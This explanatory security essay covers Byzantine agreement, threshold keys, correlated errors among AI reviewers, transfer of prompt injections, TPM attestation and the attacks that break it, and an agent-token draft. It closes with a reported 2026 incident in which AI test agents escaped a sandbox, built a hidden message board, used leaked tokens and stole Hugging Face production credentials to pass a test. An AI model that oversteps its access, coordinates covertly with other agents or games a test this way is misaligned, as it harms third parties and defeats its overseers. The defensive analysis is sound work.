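In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) study how a group can agree when some members may be traitors and no one knows which. Generals of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. A traitor can do anything, including telling different generals different things. Engineers now call this kind of failure a Byzantine fault. The term fits a compromised principal well, because the principal's keys are genuine and it can tell the registry one thing and the build server another.

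A Byzantine protocol is for members that lie selectively. Checksums catch accidentally flipped bits just as well, according to lecture notes from Harvard.

If messages are unsigned, three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same loyal order when one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. Or the commander may have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

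A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants relays the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and receive the same three versions, so they make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals when messages are unsigned.

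With signed messages, three generals are enough to handle one traitor, and the method works for any number of traitors. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat. A commander who signs two different orders is caught when the lieutenants compare them, and both lieutenants can then follow a rule they fixed beforehand, such as retreating.

The generals must also be able to tell when a message is missing. In a computer network, this requires a known maximum message delay and clocks that roughly agree. An attacker who can slow internet traffic can delay messages beyond that maximum.

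### Why four replicas, and why three must agree

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that runs a service on several replicas, machines that each keep a full copy of the service's data. A slow network may delay the protocol's answer but never makes it wrong. Suppose the company uses n replicas to record which build of its package it has approved, and up to f of those replicas may be compromised.

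The f compromised replicas may never answer, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replicas have answered. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, and then f of the answers received may be false. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f false ones. So n must be greater than 3f, and the smallest system has 3f + 1 replicas. Signatures don't lower this number, because they can't show whether a silent replica is slow or compromised.

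Each important step needs the agreement of a quorum of 2f + 1 replicas. Two quorums have 4f + 2 places between them, but there are only 3f + 1 replicas to fill them, so the number of replicas in both is at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

At most f replicas are compromised, so at least one replica in both quorums is honest.

For f = 1, there are four replicas, A, B, C and D, and any three form a quorum. Suppose D is compromised, and A, C and D have approved the clean build as version 4.2. D then tries to get the build with the back door approved under the same number. It needs two more approvals. B hasn't yet approved a build for 4.2, but the other approval would have to come from A or C, which are honest and won't approve a second build under the same number. If quorums had only two members, D could approve one build with A and the other with B. D also can't block the clean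 build by staying silent, because A, B and C form a quorum without it.

The protection works without anyone finding out that D is compromised. It requires extra machines but adds little time. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system took 3 per cent longer than a standard one to finish a common test.

Over the years, though, an intruder might take over a second replica and then a third. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000), therefore restart each replica on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects it. A timer, which the replica's software can't change, passes control to a small program in read-only memory. That program starts the recovery, and the replica then repairs its data from the others. Replicas also replace the keys they use to authenticate messages, for example every minute. The limit of f compromised replicas then applies to a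 window of a few minutes instead of the system's whole life. In Castro and Liskov's tests, windows of two to ten minutes slowed the service very little.

An intruder who got in through a software flaw can exploit the same flaw again after the restart, but must do so on more than f machines within one window. Restarting an AI agent may achieve less, because the malicious bug report is still in its queue.

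### Splitting one key among several holders

The registry in the running example accepts one signature from the company, not a quorum. The company can still require a quorum internally by using a threshold signature, which divides the signing key into n shares so that any k holders can sign together but fewer than k can't. The result can have the same form as an ordinary signature, in which case the registry doesn't have to change anything.

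Threshold signatures usually rely on a method for sharing secrets that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover a secret. The person sharing it draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder one point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the holders receive 10, 13 and 16. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To sign, each holder uses its share of the key to make a partial signature, and anyone can combine the partial signatures, so the holders never need to bring the whole key together on one machine.

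The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key. They add a second line that passes through zero:

| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 31 |

The new shares still give 7. But a thief who copied holder 1's share last month and holder 2's share this month has 10 and 23, which give −3. To get the key, the thief has to copy two holders' shares between one refresh and the next. In practice, every holder contributes its own random line, so that no one knows the total, and each must delete its old share. The public key stays the same, and the registry doesn't need updating.

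A threshold scheme requires a minimum number of shares, regardless of who holds them. Separation of duty also specifies who must take part, so that whoever prepares a release can't also approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this idea in 1975, arguing that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can keep the keys. The company could let the release agent propose a version and have a separate test service confirm that the package matches the reviewed source code. If the registry required both signatures, neither credential alone would be enough to publish a release.

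Requiring two credentials protects against a compromised holder only if that holder can't get both. If the release agent can edit the test service's configuration, or request a replacement for the service's key through the releases mailbox, a single compromise still reaches the customers. The same is true if the holders share their keys, as some AI agents did in July 2026.

### A small shared cause outweighs everything else

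All of this arithmetic assumes that no more than f holders are compromised at once. Suppose each of four holders has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given period, independently of the others. The chance that more than one is compromised is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06 per cent. Now add a 0.5 per cent chance of some shared cause that corrupts all four, such as a flaw in software they all run. The total becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0006, or about 0.56 per cent, more than nine times as high. Adding holders hardly helps:

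| Chance of exceeding the limit | One holder, none may fail | Four holders, one may fail | Seven holders, two may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 1% | 0.06% | 0.003% |
| With a 0.5% shared cause | 1.5% | 0.56% | 0.50% |

Going from one holder to four cuts the risk by a factor of about 17 without the shared cause, but by a factor of less than three with it. Adding three more holders when the shared cause is present reduces the risk by almost nothing.

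Castro and Liskov acknowledge in a longer account, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), that there is "little benefit" in replication when failures are strongly correlated. They suggest giving replicas different administrators, locations, configurations and software.

Even separately written programs can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A recent repetition with 48 versions written by AI coding agents also found substantial common failures. In another study, taking a majority vote among five AI-written versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Voting still helped, but a company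 that assumed independence would badly underestimate its risk.

### Do AI agents fail independently?

Four agents running the same model with the same instructions are close to four copies of one program, so a bug report that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Researchers have measured how much it helps to use different models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So better models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be no more independent.

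Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one question. These were all wrong on 51. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, where independence would have predicted almost 100. Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, φ = 0.391, into a number of effectively independent votes:

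k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges never raises the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6. People disagree on many of the questions too, but the figure was also between 2.0 and 2.5 on tests where the panel did much better.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

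For two reviewers with error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same bad change is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of models judging whether claims are true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. Suppose the company has one reviewing agent that misses 10 per cent of bad changes and another that misses 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36 they miss about 2.9 per cent, and with 0.26 about 2.2. Diversity helps here, but not nearly enough to justify multiplying the error rates. In the experiment itself, the share of false claims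 that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and under a second method of reading the models it rose slightly. The accuracy of the reviewers mattered more than their families.

These experiments measure honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose the input. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested whether prompt injections that work on one model also work on others. Injections that succeeded against GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that succeeded against the weaker DeepSeek-R1. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar result from a public competition. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models tested, worked on the other models at rates between 44 and 81 per cent.

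So an attacker facing a mixed panel should start with its toughest member. Suppose an attack that fools this member also fools each of the other three 60 per cent of the time, independently, which is a generous assumption. The attack then fools at least two of those three about 65 per cent of the time, which gives the attacker a quorum of three out of four. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may resist more attacks. But the attacks that still get through would matter most here, and in these tests the attacks that beat the strongest models transferred best to other models.

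Letting the panel members talk to one another can make matters worse. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that language model agents conform to majorities, so an owner should collect each agent's verdict before showing it the other agents' verdicts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) also proposes measuring which models fail together on the task and choosing the panel accordingly.

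### Who should run the protocol?

Language models don't reliably follow fixed procedures such as agreement protocols. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents built on two small Qwen3 models had to agree on a number, and none of them had a stake in which number they chose. A single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. On school mathematics problems, groups of agents kept reaching consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7 per cent of the group, far beyond the classical limit of one third. This doesn't refute Lamport and colleagues, whose loyal lieutenant can't tell from the word "retreat" whether the commander said it. An agent can check a sum for itself and ignore everyone who gets it wrong. Members who can check an answer independently don't need to outnumber the liars, but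 they have no such check when deciding whether to trust a new contributor to the repository.

The company can avoid the first problem by having ordinary software count the votes and enforce the quorum, with the agents only supplying verdicts.

### What agreement can't settle

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to ensure that a few traitors couldn't make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They found this hard to state precisely because it would require defining a bad plan, which they didn't attempt, so they settled for a majority vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case, they argue, neither choice could be called bad. This is reasonable for generals who have each looked at the enemy, but a majority vote doesn't help when four loyal agents read the same bug report and all conclude that the build script needs the attacker's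 line.

The protocol may even help spread malicious input, because it ensures that every honest member works from the same input. Lamport and colleagues note that it does this even when the input is meaningless, and they recommend several separate input devices, such as redundant radars. The company could do something similar by giving one reviewer the bug report and another only the changed code and a description of what the program should do. An attacker would then have to get persuasive text into both reviewers' inputs.

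Some work can't be replicated. Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic, so that the same request always produces the same result. Building a package can meet this condition if the company sets up its tools carefully, so four machines could build version 4.2 and compare the files. This would expose a compromised build server, but not a back door in the source code. But four agents asked to fix a bug will write four different fixes, so comparing them shows little.

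In such cases one agent can write the fix and the others can vote on that exact text. Castro and Liskov handle small unpredictable values, such as the time a file changed, in much the same way. One replica proposes the value and the rest agree on it. They add that the replicas need a definite rule for deciding whether a proposed value is correct. A time that is hours off is easy to reject. For a fix, the company can require that it compiles and passes the tests. Beyond that, the company has to rely on the reviewers' judgement, which is subject to all the shared errors described above.

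The same approach suits actions that should happen only once, such as uploading a release or writing to a customer. The members vote on the action first, and one program carries it out. But the company probably won't want four agents to review every email, so it has to rely on narrow permissions for most of the release agent's work.

Replication also makes secrets harder to keep. Castro and Liskov leave privacy out of their guarantee, because a compromised replica can leak whatever it holds. If each of four replicas keeps the customer records and has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one can leak them is 3.9 per cent. Splitting a key into shares prevents a single replica from leaking it, but an agent that reads the customer records needs to see them whole.

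## What can attestation show about the holder of a key?

A quorum can tolerate a compromised holder that no one has identified, but an owner might prefer to examine a holder before giving it a key. The release agent's company could keep the registry key on a separate key server, which would give it only to a machine that proves, through attestation, that it is running the approved agent software.

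An attacker who controls a machine can make its software report false information about itself. Measured boot avoids this problem by recording each piece of software before it runs.

### Measured boot

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with its own signing keys and a set of registers that software can't simply overwrite. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) explains how the chip keeps track of what a machine has loaded. A program's measurement is the hash of its file. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and with a good one it is impractical to find different data with the same fingerprint. Older TPMs use SHA-1 and TPM 2 chips use SHA-256, according to *Measured Boot*, a documentation page for the open-source firmware coreboot.

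On the release agent's machine, the process might go like this:

1. The machine starts with the register at zero. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that will load the operating system, and sends the measurement to the chip.
2. The chip combines the measurement with the register's old value: new = H(old, measurement).
3. Only then does the bootloader run. It measures the kernel in the same way before starting it.
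4. The kernel measures each program before loading it, including the agent's.

The final value depends on every component and on their order:

R = H(H(H(0, bootloader), kernel), agent program)

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader. The machine measures the replacement before running it, so the register already holds a different value, R_bad. The replacement can send the chip further measurements, but the chip mixes each one into the existing value. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a number x for which H(R_bad, x) equals the value the company expects, which is impractical. Restarting the machine resets the register to zero, but the machine then measures the bootloader again.

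In the design that Sailer (2004) describes, a remote checker can challenge the machine, which returns the chip's signed register value and a list of the individual measurements. The checker recalculates the register value from the list, so any change to the list produces a mismatch. The signature also covers a random number that the checker has just chosen, which stops the machine from replaying an answer it gave before it was attacked. The checker still has to decide whether it trusts the programs on the list.

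### Releasing a key to an approved machine

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties standard names. The attester (here, the agent's machine) produces the evidence, the verifier (a checking service) compares it with expected values, and the relying party (the key server) uses the result to make a decision. The verifier also depends on the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

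The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. A passport works while the verifier is offline, but it may be out of date, like an access token that a registry accepts without checking with the issuer.

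One of Birkholz and colleagues' examples is a manufacturer that releases a machine learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device that passes attestation. The company could release its registry key similarly:

1. The key server sends the agent's machine a random number.
2. The machine creates a temporary key pair and returns signed evidence covering the random number, the register and the temporary public key.
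3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the register with the approved value.
4. The key server encrypts the registry key so that only the temporary private key can decrypt it.

Including the temporary key ties the evidence to the machine that will receive the secret. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a healthy machine's evidence and collect the registry key.

A TPM can also do this without a network by "sealing" a key, which means encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only when the registers hold chosen values. If a thief starts the machine from another disk, the values are different and the chip does not decrypt the key. The same happens after an ordinary software update, unless the company seals the key to the new values first.

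### Enclaves, virtual machines and workloads

To judge a whole computer, a verifier typically has to assess everything loaded since the computer started. Flicker, a system built by McCune and colleagues, reduces what must be assessed to a small piece of code. It pauses the operating system, runs the sensitive code in isolation and then resumes the operating system. Flicker adds as few as 250 lines to the code that must be trusted. Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, adds almost 50,000, plus potentially millions for the operating system it relies on.

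Flicker's protected block holds at most 64 kilobytes, which is far too small for a language model. An enclave, such as those in Intel's SGX, is a part of a program's memory that even the operating system can't read. A confidential virtual machine extends this protection to a whole operating system and its programs, using processor features such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Engineers call all of these trusted execution environments. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that newer versions can also cover graphics processors, on which large models usually run. But with a confidential virtual machine, the verifier must again assess a whole operating system.

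Many companies use a lighter kind of attestation to identify programs on their own servers. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and its implementation SPIRE as one way to identify AI agents. SPIRE first identifies the machine on which a program is running. A helper on that machine then queries the kernel or container platform for details about the process requesting an identity, such as the account it runs under or the software image it started from. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered, the process receives a short-lived credential.

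The release agent could therefore get its credentials without storing a password. The strength of the evidence depends on what the entry checks. An entry that checks only the account accepts any program running under that account, and adding an image's hash restricts it to that image. An attacker who controls the kernel can supply the expected answers in either case.

### From a measurement to a trustworthy holder

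To conclude from an accepted measurement that the agent will act as the company intended, the key server needs four premises:

1. The hardware reports honestly.
2. The measurement covers everything that affects the agent's behaviour.
3. Nothing relevant has changed since the measurement.
4. Software with this measurement behaves well.

### Is the hardware honest?

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

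| Attack | Memory type | Cost of the device or setup | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's device can be built at home from second-hand electronics. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A dishonest owner of the machine has both physical access and control of the kernel.

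*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks largely to one design choice. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and changing this requires new hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call the design a step back from earlier consumer chips. Intel chose it to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

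The attacks can falsify attestation as well as expose secrets. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from machines that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. An attacker with such a key can sign evidence for software running with no protection, and the signature will be genuine. They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own. An earlier estimate had put the cost of the setup for such an attack at about $170,000.

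The manufacturers regard these attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and advised relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. It added that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations.

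This position is reasonable if the release agent runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, where an intruder would have to get past guards to install a device. It is much less reassuring if the agent belongs to a contractor who keeps the server in an office. Some blockchain networks had admitted any machine with valid evidence, whoever owned it, so the attacks removed their basis for trusting those machines.

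Attestation of code does not show who has custody of the machine running it. Rezabek (2025) observes in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation for confidential virtual machines certifies what code is running but not where. Rezabek's design links that evidence to a TPM in the same chassis, so a checker can confirm that the machine belongs to a trusted data centre. Birkholz and colleagues had already suggested that owners could vouch for only their own devices, because physical possession makes many attacks possible.

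Intel has specified a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for this had not shipped when an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses trusted execution hardware, wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. According to the post, every network that published a response to the attacks already had other controls on who could join or added them. Such controls make the attacks harder, but whoever checks an attestation then has to trust the operator as well as the chip maker.

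### Is the measurement complete?

A virtual machine receives tables from its host that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory. The Ritual engineer reports that Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables. So a checker can confirm that the firmware matches the binary Google published and still not know whether the tables add a back door.

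Ordinary configuration causes similar problems. A web server's settings file may have the expected hash while a command-line option makes the server load a different file. When a machine runs a script, the kernel measures the interpreter, the program that carries out the script's instructions, but may treat the script as ordinary data, in which case the interpreter has to measure the script.

For an AI agent, the largest omission from attestation may be the model. If the company rents a model over the internet, its machine can measure only the program that sends requests to the provider. The provider could replace the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds) without changing any measurement on the company's machine. The company would need the provider to attest the model separately.

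### Has anything changed since?

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. If the agent's machine has been running since March, a challenge in December proves that the chip signed the register in December, but the register may still describe files as they were in March. An attacker who exploits a bug in a running program changes the program's memory but not the file that the kernel measured. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers described a similar gap in the hardware. Their device behaves normally during startup, passes all the trust checks and turns malicious later.

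The machine can measure running software again, starting with the lowest layer. To avoid detection, an attacker then has to corrupt a component after its latest measurement or operate below the layer that does the measuring. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the attester's state can always change just after it produces the evidence, so a checker can only limit the evidence's age.

Suppose a machine measures itself every ten minutes and the key server accepts each attestation result for five minutes after it is issued. An attacker who compromises the machine just after a measurement has up to ten minutes before the next one. A result issued at the end of that period is still based on the old measurement, and the server accepts it for another five minutes. The exposure window is therefore up to 15 minutes, provided that the measurement can detect the change and the server controls each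 use of the key. If the server has already released the key to the machine, the machine still has it after attestation fails.

### Does the measured code behave well?

A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it is secure. The OpenSSH flaws that let attackers become superuser were in the program's own code or its libraries, so a machine with these flaws would have passed attestation if it was running the software its owner had approved. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant processor, ran only a single program with well-defined inputs, yet attackers still compromised applications that couldn't handle hostile input.

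A verifier can learn more from attestation when the program is small. Someone can read a 250-line program and might prove that no input will make it reveal a key. The hash then connects that proof to the running copy. Nobody can currently do the same for the weights of a large language model, so the verifier has to rely on tests of how the model behaved on other inputs.

### The same measurement before and after an injection

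If the company runs the model itself, it can measure the parts of the agent that should stay fixed:

M = H(weights, system prompt, tool list, agent program)

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the tool list defines what the agent can call. The agent's next action depends on all of these and on its context, the text it has read and written during the task:

action = f(weights, system prompt, tool list, agent program, context, chance)

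Suppose the agent reads the bug report asking for an extra line in the build script. The report becomes part of the context and the agent adds the line, but M does not change. If the key server challenges the machine before and after the agent reads the report, the two answers differ only in the random number and the signature. A verifier that decides by M has to accept both or reject both.

| What happens | Does M change? |
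|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weights | yes |
| Someone edits the system prompt or adds a tool | yes |
| A bug report injects an instruction | no |
| The agent reads a false entry in its memory file | no |
| The approved weights already contain a back door | no |
| The approved model pursues an unintended aim on an unfamiliar task | no |

A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so any document it reads can act like an unmeasured script. Booth and colleagues describe agents as acquiring further context while they work, possibly several times in one task. Measuring the agent when it starts therefore covers only part of what will determine its actions.

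Adding the context to the hash wouldn't solve this. M would then change with every email, honest or malicious, so the verifier would have no list of acceptable values to compare it with. The verifier could read the context and look for injected instructions, but that requires judgement, and reviewers make mistakes and can themselves be misled.

Measuring the fixed parts is still useful. If the company has tested a model thoroughly, attestation shows that the release agent runs the tested weights and prompt rather than a cheaper or altered substitute. It can also keep the registry key from an attacker who installs different software.

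### Attesting properties and outputs

Under property attestation, the verifier certifies that the software has some property, such as this month's security patches, instead of reporting its exact hash. The key server then doesn't have to update its list of accepted hashes after every patch. RFC 9334 allows property attestation because a verifier's result may contain more detailed claims than pass or fail. The relying party can conclude that a particular verifier found the property under the verifier's own policy.

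An agent's certificate might state that the model resisted 99 per cent of the prompt injections in a test. If an attacker can make 100 attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. A real attacker would also look for attempts that do better than those in the test. The certificate helps in choosing between models, but it can't tell the registry whether the agent has been misled this time.

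Signed outputs give evidence about a particular run. Flicker's attestation can cover a piece of code, its inputs and its outputs. McCune and colleagues used this for a detector that searches a remote machine for hidden malware. An administrator can confirm that the detector ran correctly and that nobody changed its output.

A similar record for the release agent could show that the approved model, given a certain context, produced a certain change to the build script. A checker could conclude that the model wrote the change and nobody edited it afterwards. An investigator with the full context could find the bug report that led to the change. But if the model followed an injected instruction, the record would accurately show the approved agent writing the back door. To learn much from the record, the checker also needs the text of the context, which may include customers' emails.

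### Binding a token to an instruction

In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposes tokens that record the task an agent is supposed to be doing. Yakung submitted the draft in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It was an individual proposal without formal standing and was due to expire that September.

Suppose an engineer tells the release agent to "prepare version 4.2 from the approved changes". The protocol would work as follows:

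1. The issuer hashes the instruction and signs a token containing the hash, the engineer's identity, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The token lasts an hour by default and a day at most.
2. If the agent needs a helper, it asks the issuer for a child token. The issuer refuses any operation that the parent token doesn't cover and never lets the child outlast the parent.
3. The child token contains the same instruction hash and a list of token identifiers leading back to the original. The chain can have at most ten delegations.
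4. A server that receives the token checks its signature and expiry, checks that the list has the right length and ends with this token's identifier, and looks for the token on a revocation list. It must also check that the token permits the requested operation.

The ancestry shows which tokens the issuer recorded between the engineer's request and this token, and that no delegation was supposed to widen the permissions. It doesn't show that the agents holding those tokens were sound. If the registry also has the instruction's text, it can hash the text and confirm that the token belongs to that task. The text has to match exactly, because even an extra space changes the hash.

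If the agent follows the malicious bug report and requests a child token for publishing, which the engineer's instruction allowed, the issuer copies the original hash into the child token and every check at the registry succeeds. Yakung criticises OAuth because a server can't detect that an injection has corrupted a token's purpose. ACAP has the same weakness, because its hash is the same whether or not this has happened. The draft's security notes state that the credentials "do not prevent a legitimate credential from being used by a compromised agent".

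Yakung expects the hash to help detect misuse afterwards. An investigator could use it to establish which instruction the task began with, then compare that instruction with the agent's logged actions. Somebody still has to judge the agent's conduct by deciding whether a new line in the build script was part of preparing version 4.2.

The draft also has an optional field for a checksum of the agent's program, meant to reveal whether someone has substituted another agent. The draft doesn't specify who measures the program. Without evidence from hardware, the checksum is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, a checksum of the local program also doesn't cover the model's weights.

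Capping a child token's expiry at its parent's does not expire the child when someone revokes the parent, although Yakung writes in the draft that it effectively does, even at servers that don't consult the revocation list. If the company revokes a 24-hour parent token after one hour, a child token can keep working at such a server for up to 23 more hours.

The steps for issuing a child token also don't include checking whether the parent has been revoked, although the draft elsewhere requires verifiers to consult the revocation list every time. An issuer that followed only the listed steps could give a revoked agent a new child token. The child's identifier wouldn't be on the list, so a server checking only that identifier would accept it. The issuer could prevent this by checking every token in the chain before signing a new one.

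## What have AI agents done with valid credentials?

A machine can run the software its owner approved, hold only genuine credentials and still do things the owner never intended. The best-documented case is from 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report is detailed enough for readers to follow the break-in from one credential to the next.

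The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes intended to keep them off the internet. Because the agents sometimes needed software packages, OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, which fetches packages from public registries and stores them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. No outsider directed the agents. They were trying to pass the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might host the answers.

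Over about ten weeks, agents used four kinds of credential:

| Credential | How agents got it | When they used it | Defence it got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI supplied it | from May | separate sandboxes for separate agents |
| Other people's access tokens | found in public places online | from 13 May | login checks that accept a token from anyone |
| Hugging Face's production credentials | taken from its servers | 11 to 13 July | the boundary between users and internal systems |
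| Forged administrator tokens | signed with a stolen key | 13 and 19 July | signature checks and revocation of single tokens |

### A package store becomes a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, they built this message board with the shared credential they had been given, without exploiting any flaw.

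OpenAI had given the agents permission to use a package store. Their authority was larger than that permission, because each agent could read what another wrote there. A diagram with the arrows that Miller and Shapiro recommend, from each agent to the store and from the store back to the agents, would have revealed the channel. A download-only credential would have blocked these notes, but perhaps not every message. OpenAI later found that agents in training had also put messages into web addresses that a shared index page stored.

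By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with help from the board. A month later, agents found a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then created accounts of their own.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down on 4 July. The next day, eight days after the first alert, responders found the unauthorised account, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

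### Tokens left in public

The agents also used strangers' credentials. On 13 May, one agent searched Hugging Face with a user's token that was already exposed online. On 10 July, another found 14 tokens in a public dataset, checked that they gave write access to Hugging Face and posted them to the message board for other agents to use.

These tokens were genuine and nobody had revoked them, so Hugging Face's servers had no reason to refuse them. Proof of possession would have stopped an agent that had only the token. Earlier revocation would have worked too, but owners often leave exposed credentials in place for years. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If owners cancel them at a steady rate, half will stop working in roughly five years. Owners likely delay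 because they don't know what cancelling a credential will break, as suggested by the title of The Hacker News' article on the same data, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 working keys for GitHub applications, including some with administrator access.

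### Credentials taken from production servers

Write access let the agents upload datasets to Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one of them exploited a flaw in how the site processed an uploaded dataset, and a production server returned its settings, which contained credentials. The agents posted the credentials to the message board within 26 minutes, and agents in separate tests picked them up.

Over the next two days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to its cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI calculates that they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

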